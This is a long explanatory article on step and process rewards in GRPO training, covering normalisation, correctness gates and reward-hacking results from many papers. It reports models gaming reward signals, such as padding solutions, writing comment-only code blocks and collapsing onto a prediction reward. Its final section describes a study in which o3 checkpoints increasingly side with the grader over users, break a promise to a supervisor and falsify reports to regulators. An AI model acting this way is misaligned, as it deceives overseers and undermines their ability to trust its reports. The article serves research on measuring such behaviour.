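|---|---|---|
| Total reward, with the length penalty | 16.0% | 0 of 40 |
| Accuracy | 76.3% | 29 of 40 |

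Wrong answers nearly always differ in length, so the total reward varies within almost every group. A filter that checks for variation in total reward therefore keeps almost every group, and the software gives no warning. Filtering on accuracy instead takes more compute, because the program has to generate about 1.7 times as many batches to replace the groups it discards.

Removing the division without using any filter also worked, with accuracy ending at 71.8% on GSM8K. On the harder MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model ended at 67.5%, compared with zero under ordinary GRPO. Each result comes from a single run, but together with Wang's results they show that the same two remedies worked with different models, tasks and rewards.

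Favouring the longest wrong answers, or wrong answers in the correct format, did no harm, and accuracy after 40 updates was above 73%. Yu's explanation is that a very short response omits the answer, while a long or correctly formatted one can still contain it. Task difficulty also matters. The 7-billion-parameter model already solved 91.3% of GSM8K problems, and at most one group in 32 contained only wrong answers, so the penalty could have little effect. Yu therefore recommends measuring the share of all-fail groups before adding any shaping.

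### When developers want the cancellation

Many developers add step rewards so that a model can learn from all-fail groups. If the step score ranks failures well, λ dropping out may be helpful.

*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method built on this idea. Its agents do long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a retailer's database from damaged files. The software creates the correct database before damaging the files, so it has the right state for every stage. After each turn, it compares the agent's work with that state and computes a progress score between 0 and 1. A rollout's reward is 0.25 times its last progress score, plus 1 if it passes the final check. When every rollout in a group fails, those that got further have higher advantages.

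Hu and colleagues consider this safe because the score measures real progress. They accept a task only if 14 attempts to cheat all score zero, and the progress score reaches 1 only when the work would pass the final check. Their 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of a set of computing and mathematics tasks within five attempts, 65% more than before training. This comparison with the untrained model doesn't isolate the effect of the progress score.

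Even an exact progress score can miss a mistake. Hu and colleagues show a group of eight rollouts that all failed. One had built the complete database but never submitted it. Because it had the highest progress score, GRPO would reinforce everything it did, including not submitting.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, also train on groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, but limit the effect of those groups. A reward model ranks the solutions in each group, and higher ranks earn a small bonus. After standardisation, the method caps the advantage of any wrong answer and sets a floor for that of any right one. Because the cap is applied after the division, it can't cancel out as a smaller λ can. If the cap were 0.1, the four failed rollouts in the first example would get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.1 and 0.1. The model would still learn to avoid the worst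 failures, but training would only weakly reinforce the best ones. Niu and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO on mathematics and logic problems.

### Alternatives to dividing by the group's standard deviation

The simplest alternative is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, a variant known as Dr. GRPO. The four failed rollouts then have advantages of ±0.03 and ±0.01 at λ = 0.1, and a tenth of that at λ = 0.01. Right answers in other groups have advantages of several tenths, so the outcome reward dominates the batch again. But if every rollout in the batch fails, an optimiser such as Adam may restore much of the step reward's lost strength, because it adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient.

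*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to keep the division. It proves that, under certain conditions, the division acts as an adaptive step size. The gradient changes more slowly on problems whose rewards vary less, so the algorithm can safely take larger steps on them. In the paper's experiments, the division improved accuracy for models with about 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1, for which a group in which every answer fails has no gradient to magnify, so it doesn't support the division once a step reward is present.

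Dropping the division also gives hard problems less relative weight. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group of eight answers with one right has 66% as much weight as an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% without the division. If a team removes it to make a step reward safe, the model may learn more slowly from rare successes, which are often why the team added a step reward.

Another option is to standardise the outcome and the step rewards separately, and apply the weight afterwards. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, do this for agents that operate desktop software, using

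A = A_out + α A_step

where α is the weight of the step rewards. In an all-fail group A_out is zero, but α remains. With α at 0.1, the advantages in the example would be about ±0.13 and ±0.04. Shang and colleagues report higher success rates with this method.

The weight then has its intended effect, but dividing each reward by its own standard deviation still stretches small differences to a fixed size. Step scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This may be why Wang's run with separate standardisation reached only 27.9% in the larger evaluation, although it avoided collapse. A second seed reached 32.1%, also below its baseline. Verma tried separate standardisation in four versions of the search agent, with separate rewards for answer quality, use of evidence and cost. None of the four versions beat an earlier one without it. Verma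 attributes this to overlap between the rewards, which produced updates that partly cancelled each other.

With the weight outside the division, a developer can at least make a step reward weak enough to be harmless. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, added a standardised step reward to the GRPO advantage of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reward estimated how much each part of a solution changed the chance of a right answer. Weights from 0.25 to 1 brought no measurable benefit or harm. Over 14 pairs of runs, accuracy after 32 updates was equivalent to that of outcome-only GRPO, within three points. With a weight of 5, accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with outcome-only GRPO.

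Wang also removed the prediction task from the reward and instead trained the model to write the correct prediction with a separate loss, which GRPO's division doesn't affect. With this loss, the 4B model's success rates in the 140-game ALFWorld evaluation were 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1% for three seeds, each above its baseline (42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6%).

The content of the predictions doesn't seem to have caused the gain. When Wang shuffled the correct predictions so that they no longer matched the situation, the first seed reached 81.4%, and with random words it reached 87.1%. The extra training pass apparently helped whatever the text was. It was less reliable with the larger 8B model, where one seed reached 85.0% with correct predictions but the other two fell to zero and stayed there, even though the prediction task was no longer part of the reward.

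## Does paying for good steps only when the answer is right solve the problem?

A step reward does most of its damage by making wrong answers profitable. Developers can prevent this with a correctness gate, which pays for good steps only if the final answer is right. In its simplest form the reward is a product,

R = R_out × R_proc

where R_out is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_proc is a score between 0 and 1 for the steps.

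### Four solutions under two rules

Suppose a judge gives well-reasoned solutions a step score of 0.9 and badly reasoned ones 0.3. The table compares the product with an additive reward at two weights:

| Solution | R_out + 0.5 R_proc | R_out + 4 R_proc | R_out × R_proc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well reasoned | 1.45 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Right, badly reasoned | 1.15 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, well reasoned | 0.45 | 3.6 | 0 |
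| Wrong, badly reasoned | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0 |

With the additive reward, both right solutions score higher than both wrong ones if λ is below about 1.67. Above that, the well-reasoned wrong solution scores higher than the badly reasoned right one. The product never ranks a wrong solution above a right one, and it gives both wrong solutions zero.

In the pen problem, suppose R_proc is the share of good lines. Solution A then gets a reward of 1, D gets 1/3, and B and C get 0. The GRPO advantages are +1.63 for A, 0 for D, and −0.82 for both B and C. Training no longer reinforces D, whose two mistakes cancel, but B has two good lines and still gets the same advantage as C, which has no good lines.

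When outcomes are either 0 or 1, multiplying is the same as adding a step term only to right answers, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows for length penalties. The two methods differ when the outcome is a continuous score, because a gate then needs a threshold for what counts as right. In that paper's experiments, the thresholds led to overly short responses and lower task reward. Verma instead uses a smooth gate, which multiplies the points for good behaviour by F × σ(F), where F is the answer's F1 score and σ is the logistic function. A wrong answer gets none of the points, one with an F1 of 0.5 gets 31%, and a perfect one gets 73%.

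*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared rewards with and without a gate. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 105 mathematics problems, using an AI judge to score the reasoning from 1 to 5. The model solved 21 of 46 test problems when trained with a strict gate, 19 when wrong answers could receive a small reward, and 18 with no gate. These differences are too small to show which reward works best. A more informative result is that, without the gate, 34.2% of wrong responses had a reasoning score of 3 or more.

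### Visual search with human examples

*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used the product to train agents that answer questions about large images by cropping and zooming at most six times. An agent can look in the wrong places and still guess correctly, and an outcome reward gives that guess full credit. To define a good search, one person answered 1,104 training questions while software recorded which parts of the image they inspected. During training, an AI judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, compares each successful search with the human one for the same question. It scores five qualities, including whether the crops show the evidence and whether each new crop adds information.

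With this gated reward, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 44.26% over six benchmarks, compared with 33.98% for the outcome-only control. The margin on three other models was between 2.5 and 6.3 points. Part of the 10-point gap on the 4B model arose because teaching it to use the crop tool had already lowered its accuracy from 40.07% to 31.36%. When Chen and colleagues taught tool use in a way that barely lowered its accuracy, it reached 49.02% with the gated reward and 43.15% with the control, a gap of 5.87 points.

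Changing the step score while keeping the gate had a large effect on accuracy. Accuracy reached only 36.41% when the judge scored steps without the human example. It fell to 28.63%, more than five points below the outcome-only control, when the team paired each question with the human search for a different question. A bad step score can therefore reduce accuracy even when wrong answers get no reward.

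The evidence for better searching is weaker than the evidence for better accuracy. Among right answers, average search quality was 84.77 with the gated reward and 82.08 with outcome rewards. But Chen and colleagues report no separate judge for this measurement, so the model may partly have learned what its training judge scores highly. They also argue that outcome rewards reduce search quality, which fell from 71.54 to 65.56 on the hardest benchmark while accuracy rose from 6.60% to 8.49%. Those accuracies correspond to 7 and 9 right answers out of 106, so the quality scores are based on very few searches.

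### Labelling the steps of right solutions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, train a mathematics model in two stages and use a gate only in the second. The first stage breaks hard problems into sub-questions with checkable answers, so that the model can earn something before it solves the whole problem. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini labels each step of a right solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal, or an error. The reward is

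R_proc = S × Φ × 1/(1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

where S is the share of useful steps, Φ is a penalty factor for the other four kinds, and N is the number of steps. The last factor favours short solutions.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B-Instruct, averaged over four benchmarks. The last five rows all start from the first-stage model:

| Training | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
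| Outcome-only control | 55.80% | 56.79% | 6,936 |
| First stage only | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |
| Full gated reward | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| One overall score instead of step labels | 63.98% | 64.14% | 7,277 |
| Without the length factor | 63.33% | 62.37% | 7,882 |
| Without the penalty factor | 60.86% | 61.00% | 5,328 |
| Without the useful-step share | 58.81% | 58.84% | 4,281 |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage. The gated second stage added half a point, or 2.4 points with a second training dataset, and even this may have come from the extra training or the doubled token limit. It more clearly improved the solutions, which became shorter and had more useful steps. The other four versions of the second stage ended up less accurate than the model they started from. When the reward left out the share of useful steps, it favoured brevity too strongly, and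 accuracy fell by seven points.

SCOPE-RL has better independent evidence of step quality than HaPRL. A different model, Gemini-3-flash-preview, produced the labels for evaluation. Its labels for whether a step was useful matched the expert consensus 88% of the time, almost as often as two experts agreed with each other. Mathematicians also compared 200 pairs of correct solutions and preferred SCOPE-RL's to the outcome-only control's in 141. That comparison covers both stages together, so it doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

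The second stage may have narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. With 128 attempts per problem on two sets of 15 AIME problems, the first-stage model solved 14 in each set, and the final model solved 12 and 13. Liu and colleagues suggest that the second stage made the model's solutions cleaner but somewhat less varied.

### A gate that opens only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does the opposite, using the PRM's scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. Each step then gets credit for its own PRM score and those of all later steps, standardised over every step in the group. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the model trains on outcomes alone, and if every answer is right, it learns nothing from the group.

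The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over six benchmarks, calculated from the individual results:

| Training reward | PRM used in every group | PRM used only in all-wrong groups |
|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores for the whole solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% (VeriGate) |

The outcome-only control scored 24.8%, and Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, scored 26.6%. Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups therefore mattered more than the method of assigning credit. Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of about 20% over the control, which is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the gain is 3.0, and more than two thirds of it comes from one benchmark, AMC. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

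To check reasoning quality, Agrawal and colleagues scored solutions with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which was not used to train these models. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.142, compared with 0.033 for the model trained on the product of PRM scores, even though the training PRM had scored the latter's solutions much higher. This is good evidence that VeriGate fits the quirks of its training PRM less closely. It doesn't show that VeriGate produces better reasoning than outcome-only training, because the comparison didn't include a model trained that way.

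VeriGate also relies on the PRM in the same groups where Wang's agents learned to be predictable. Once some answers are right, training relies on the final answer instead, but the final answer doesn't check the PRM on problems that stay unsolved. Summing positive scores could also encourage padding again.

### A gated reward that lowered performance

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that crops, rotates or enhances images and does calculations. They tried three extra rewards, each paid only for right answers:

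R = R_out × (1 + 0.5 × extra) + 0.5 × format

The process reward was a score from a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for the writing and logic of the whole reasoning text. The same model determined the consistency reward by checking whether the answer agreed with the end of the reasoning. The code reward was the share of the model's code blocks that ran successfully.

| Training | Average over seven scores |
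|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.01 |
| Outcome and format | 63.59 |
| With the process reward | 62.91 |
| With the consistency reward | 65.68 |
| With the code reward | 64.54 |

Zhang and colleagues say the process reward did poorly because its score is highly subjective and easy to hack. They give examples of hacking only for the code reward, where the model used code for trivial sums and wrote blocks that contained only comments. They say the code reward brought no gain either, although its average is about a point above the outcome-and-format baseline.

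The loss from the process reward is only 0.68 points, and two of the seven scores went up, so the loss might not recur in a second run. The 2.8-point gap between the process and consistency rewards is more informative, since both used the same gate, weight and judge. As in HaPRL and SCOPE-RL, a judge with something specific to check produced a more useful reward than one that gave a general opinion.

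### What gating costs

A gated reward is zero for every solution in an all-wrong group, which brings back the problem step rewards are often meant to solve. Agrawal and colleagues found that after one pass of outcome-only training, their smaller model still produced no right answer for 39.9% of the problems in MATH and 78.2% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection.

Developers who use a gate therefore need another way to get the first right answers. SCOPE-RL uses its first stage for this. When Liu and colleagues instead mixed the rewards from both stages from the start, accuracy reached only 60.98%. Verma also warns that a strict gate on a very hard task leaves the model with almost nothing to learn from.

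As the model improves, the step score gains influence. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the gated rewards in a group is

pv + p(1 − p)m²

where p is the share of right answers, and m and v are the mean and variance of their step scores. The first term comes from differences between right answers, and the second from the difference between right and wrong. If the step scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first term makes up 24% of the variance when half the answers are right, 56% when seven in eight are, and all of it when every answer is. In that last case, the weight of the step score also cancels.

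The step score can then lead training to discourage a correct solution. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) compare each intermediate result with one reference solution, and acknowledge that a valid solution by another route may score lower. Under their formula, a solution with the right final answer gets 1.21 if all its intermediate results match the reference and 0.35 if none do. If seven of eight solutions follow the reference and the eighth reaches the right answer by another route, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight.

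Rewarding good steps only when the answer is right gives some protection against a complete collapse. If the model exploits the step score so far that its answers start to fail, the failed attempts get no reward, and the outcome matters again in the groups that still contain a right answer. Wang's agents had no such protection, since they could earn the prediction reward while failing every task.

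### What the gate guarantees

A gate guarantees that no wrong answer earns more than a right one, as long as step scores are never negative and the answer check is reliable. If every right answer also earns something and the model can learn to solve every problem, the policy that earns the most reward always answers correctly. But the answer check can be unreliable. Many of the problems Tu and colleagues used require a proof, so an AI judge decides whether the answer is right, and it could accept a convincing but invalid proof.

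Rewarding good steps only when the final answer is right does not guarantee that a more accurate policy receives more reward when the model can't solve every problem. The expected reward is the accuracy multiplied by the average step score of the right answers, so a model can increase its reward by giving up some accuracy for better step scores. Under SCOPE-RL's formula, a right solution with ten useful steps receives 0.45, and one with a single useful step receives 0.74. A model that always takes ten useful steps and is always right would therefore receive slightly less on average than one that takes a single useful step and is right 62% of the time.

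A base reward for every right answer limits this loss. Tu and colleagues give each right answer 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning. Even the lowest reasoning score adds 0.1, so a right answer gets between 0.7 and 1. The policy with the highest reward must therefore be at least 70% as accurate as the most accurate policy the model could learn. Increasing the base raises this minimum, but makes no difference in groups where every answer is right.

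## Do step rewards change how a model reasons, and does the change last?

Many developers use step rewards because they want sound reasoning as well as right answers, and two equally accurate models can reason differently. A reward can change behaviour other than the answer. For example, it changed how often the small search agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained finished a search. It is harder to show that a step reward makes reasoning more correct, or that any improvement lasts after the reward stops.

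### Similar answers, different working

In the best-known early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and had people check its working. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right answers whose working contains at least one wrong step. Solution D in the pen problem would count only as a trace error, because its two mistakes cancel out.

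Their reinforcement learning was simpler than GRPO. To train on final answers, they generated many solutions, kept those with the right answer, and trained the model to imitate them. To train on PRM scores, they generated 96 candidates for each step and kept the highest-scoring one. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

| Training | Chosen by | Trace error | Final-answer error |
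|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then an outcome-trained reward model | Reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then a PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The models in the first two rows have almost the same final-answer error, but the one trained only on final answers made a mistake in nearly twice as many of the solutions that reached the correct answer.

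The paper's headline result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares two models that were not trained on step rewards, so it does not measure the effect of those rewards. The 14.0% is for PaLM-540B, which earlier researchers had only prompted with worked examples. The 3.4% is for a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained against a reward model that had learned from final-answer labels. The model trained on step rewards had a trace error of 3.8%. People checked 200 solutions with correct final answers per model, so the difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is about one solution.

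The outcome-trained reward model did so well because it had learned to judge steps. After each step, it predicted whether the final answer would be right, and its predictions agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. Most of the fall in trace error came from imitating people and from choosing among 96 attempts. When a PRM chose among the attempts, the imitation model already had a trace error of only 3.5%, so further training on the PRM's scores did not visibly improve the steps.

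### Scoring claims about videos

A newer experiment compares step rewards with an outcome-only control more directly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VideoVera*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, such as which way an object lies or in what order a cook did four things. Before answering, the model must list its intermediate claims in a fixed format. A program works out the correct list from existing annotations, such as camera positions and the times of actions. If the correct list has M claims, the model writes N, and K of them match in the right order, the step score is

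R_p = 2K / (N + M)

If a model writes four claims and three of them make up the whole correct list, it scores 6/7, or about 0.86. The total reward gives this score a weight of 0.45 and a right answer a weight of 0.40. The remaining 0.15 is for a valid format and for getting both the answer and the whole list right. The outcome-only control started from the same checkpoint and saw the same roughly 25,000 examples, but it earned a reward only for a right answer in a valid format.

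| Share of 1,000 test questions | Original model | Outcome-only control | With step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 39.9% | 52.3% | 55.8% |
| Exact list of claims | 9.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Both | 9.3% | 22.2% | 22.9% |

Most of the improvement in the claims occurred with outcome-only training, but both trained models were first trained on 1,600 worked examples in the required format, which probably helped.

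Ma and colleagues compared the two trained models' reasoning on the 434 questions that both answered correctly. The step-reward model gave an exact list for 229 of them and the control for 208. Only the step-reward model's list was exact on 24 questions, and only the control's was exact on 3, a split too lopsided to be chance.

The step reward improved the working on questions that both models answered correctly, but its extra right answers came with incomplete or partly wrong working. The step-reward model got both parts right on 229 of the 1,000 questions (22.9%), all of them among the 434 that both models answered correctly. It answered another 124 questions correctly that the control got wrong, but apparently none of those answers came with an exact list. The control had exact lists for 14 of the 89 questions that only it answered correctly. Over all right answers, 41.0% had an exact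 list with the step reward and 42.4% without it.

If all these figures come from the same outputs, the step-reward model leads in getting both parts right because it gained 24 questions and lost 17. That lead could easily be due to chance, though Ma and colleagues report a confidence interval that excludes zero.

A smaller experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of the step score. With 6,400 training examples and rewards for format and answer already in place, adding the step score raised the share of correct claims the model found from 58.5% to 64.0%. Answer accuracy barely changed, from 51.2% to 50.9%. When the model could earn the step reward only for a perfect list, along with the bonus for getting everything right, it found only 59.7% of the correct claims, so partial credit seems to have changed the model's reasoning.

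The new habits did not always transfer well. On TOMATO, a separate benchmark about motion, the step-reward model scored 35.8% and the control 38.5%. On 79 questions about people's movements, the step-reward model got 17 right and the control 33. In some cases it described a single movement as two, such as "right, then left" when the answer was "left". Ma and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to follow a moving camera and misapplied this to moving hands and objects. The training tasks also rewarded many long lists of movements, which may have encouraged the model to report more movements than there were.

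Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a correct list of claims doesn't necessarily describe how the model found its answer. They tested whether the model could be working backwards from the answer to write its claims. Of 38 claims about routes, all from questions the model had answered correctly, it matched 24 when it could see the video and none when it had only the question and its own answer. At least for these routes, the claims depended on what was in the video.

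### A comparison that may have mixed up its scores

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) varied the balance between step and outcome rewards. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO. The step reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. To assess the reasoning, they also checked solutions to 45 questions for contradictions and unsupported jumps, and measured how much each solution's length differed from the reference.

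| Weight of steps in the reward | Reported accuracy | Valid reasoning | Departure from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 56% | 3.00 |
| 100% | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 |
| 90% | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 |
| 50% | 57.40% | – | – |
| 10% | 49.30% | – | – |
| 0% | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 |

The step-only model had the least valid reasoning and strayed furthest from the reference length, although according to the abstract, step-only training led to more valid steps and more suitable lengths than outcome-only training. Palandye and colleagues describe the step-only model's solutions as wordy and sometimes repetitive. A small outcome reward seems to have helped a great deal, since the model trained with a 90% step weight had the most valid reasoning. On 45 questions, step-only training produced 10 valid solutions, outcome-only training 18, and training with a 90% step weight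 27. The difference between 10 and 27 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 10 and 18 could be.

More seriously, the accuracy column may not measure accuracy for the step-only model. Palandye and colleagues took the column's figures from a metric named "reward" in verl's validation log. Because verl normally uses the same reward function in training and validation, that metric would include the step reward unless the team separated the two. The step-only model's 63.73% doesn't match any whole number of right answers on the 1,319-question test set, since 840 would give 63.68% and 841 would give 63.76%. The figures for the untrained and outcome-only models do match whole numbers, 437 and 709. The ten-point advantage of step-only training may therefore come from comparing an average step score with a share of right answers. Until somebody rescores the saved models on answers alone,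 it is poor evidence that step rewards improve accuracy.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

Outcome rewards can also improve how a model handles individual steps, when it has to assess those steps to judge the outcome. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to check other models' solutions. The checker reads a problem and a solution, thinks in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, so it gets no reward for the step labels.

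The step labels improved anyway. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on only 3,200 solutions. The Instruct version's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7. The F1 score combines how well a model locates errors with how well it recognises sound solutions. The improvement depended on the model writing out its thinking first. When the Instruct model had to give its labels immediately, training raised its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

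Fan and colleagues explain the transfer with a bound from information theory. Let D be the true verdict, Y the true step labels, and R what the model has worked out before it starts to write. The written thoughts must then contain at least

H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

bits of information about the step labels. H measures remaining uncertainty, P_e is the rate of wrong verdicts, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of an event with that probability. Suppose the verdict is a coin toss before the model thinks (1 bit), the model ends up wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels would settle the verdict completely (0 bits). The thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

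This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a verdict on the whole solution can satisfy it. If a solution is wrong exactly when one of its steps is wrong, the verdict gives information about the steps even if the model can't locate the error. This seems to have happened with one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it found a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong.

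The transfer was also weaker for agents. On a test of finding the first mistake in an agent's record of actions, average accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points for three models. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, which leaves no obviously wrong step to find.

These results suggest that models can learn about steps without step labels. They do not show that outcome rewards make a model's own solutions sound. A solver can earn the full reward for writing solution D despite its mistakes, and a checker has to notice those mistakes only if they affect its verdict.

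### Paying for readable reasoning

Some rewards are meant more to make reasoning readable than to make it correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning models, describes one. R1-Zero, an earlier model trained only on rewards for correct answers and correct format, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. For R1, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If the target were English, a solution with 800 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.8.

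The developers compared training with and without this term. It kept the language consistent and left mathematical performance about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. They retained the term because people find the resulting text easier to read. Benchmarks that score only answers detect the drop in coding performance but not the improvement in readability. More readable reasoning may not be more informative, since pressure on written reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

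### What remains when the reward stops

To test whether better reasoning lasts, researchers need to train two copies of the same model for equally long, one with the step reward and one without it, and then continue training both on outcomes alone. They score the reasoning at the switch and several times afterwards. If the difference between the two shrinks, the effect is wearing off. Scoring only the answers at the end of training is not enough, because an early step reward could lead the model to more right answers without a lasting change in how it reasons.

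Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model in two stages. In the first, the model saw worked solutions with formulas or arguments missing, or with the steps shuffled, and was rewarded for restoring them. For example, putting four of six shuffled steps in the right places earned a reward of 0.67. In the second, the model solved problems itself and was rewarded only for the final answer. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO on final answers.

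| Average accuracy over four benchmarks | GRPO | Steps first, then answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.8% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.7% | 44.5% |

These averages are for one attempt per problem. Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 9.86%, but nearly half of that comes from one benchmark, where the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 2.03% to 2.76%.

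The first stage may have had a lasting benefit, but the experiment cannot show that the benefit was better reasoning, because the team did not measure the quality of the steps after either stage. The team also reports no control trained on the same 20,000 first-stage examples with a different reward. Larger models had helped prepare those examples, so the gain could come from extra practice restoring good solutions, regardless of the reward.

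Another way to withdraw a reward is to reduce it gradually, which researchers call annealing. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, did this with a bonus for whole solutions, not for steps. For each problem, their model made one additional attempt with a worked example in the prompt. If that attempt succeeded, it replaced one of the eight ordinary attempts. In one version of the method it also earned a bonus of

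1 − t/T

at update t of T, so a right answer of this kind earned 2 at the start, 1.5 halfway through and 1 at the end.

Comparing training with and without the bonus suggests a trade-off between mathematics and other subjects. On mathematics, the bonus lowered average accuracy from 52.5% to 51.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 65.7% to 65.0% for Qwen3-8B. On three tests of other subjects, it raised the average from 57.1% to 59.7% for the smaller model and from 74.3% to 75.3% for the larger. With or without the bonus, both models scored higher in mathematics than they did with ordinary GRPO.

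This control shows what the bonus contributed by the end of training, but not whether the effect lasts, because the bonus reaches zero only at the last update and the model never trained without it. The bonus's influence may not have faded smoothly, since Huang and colleagues divide by the group's standard deviation. In groups where every attempt is right, this cancels out the size of the bonus, so it keeps its full influence until it disappears.

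Neither study included the control needed to show that a change in reasoning lasts. The closest evidence comes from older experiments by Uesato and colleagues, who also trained their imitation model further on final answers alone. The model's better reasoning seems to have lasted through this training. With majority voting, its trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, compared with 19.8% for the model trained on final answers without first imitating people. When a reward model chose the solution, trace error fell from 4.4% to 3.7%.

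But that model had learned its working by imitation, not from a step reward. Each round of training also restarted from the imitation model's parameters, which protected that working. And the two human checkers often disagreed. The 12.1% figure falls to 4.6% if both had to find a mistake and rises to 19.6% if one was enough.

Harm can also outlast a reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, the collapsed agents did not recover after their prediction reward had faded almost to zero.

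### Does training teach a model to please the grader?

How long a model keeps writing good steps may depend on why it writes them. If they have become a habit, they should continue until further training changes it. If the model writes whatever it expects to score well, it could drop them as soon as it believes nobody rewards them. A team can't tell these cases apart from ordinary outputs alone, because the model writes good steps in both cases while the reward is in place.

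Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, developed a way to separate them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model in training, testing or use. In one of their examples, a model answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, because the request came with a stray block of data showing that a grader rewarded even ones.

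To measure this tendency, they train two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy reads that OpenAI's grader prefers a certain style of code, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. Neither set of documents describes how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks. If double quotation marks appear much more often in the copy trained to believe the grader prefers them, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents give the grader and users opposite preferences because otherwise the model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

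They applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some of the longer ones.

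The same change appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint looked very honest or very dishonest depending on which behavior it inferred the grader preferred. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

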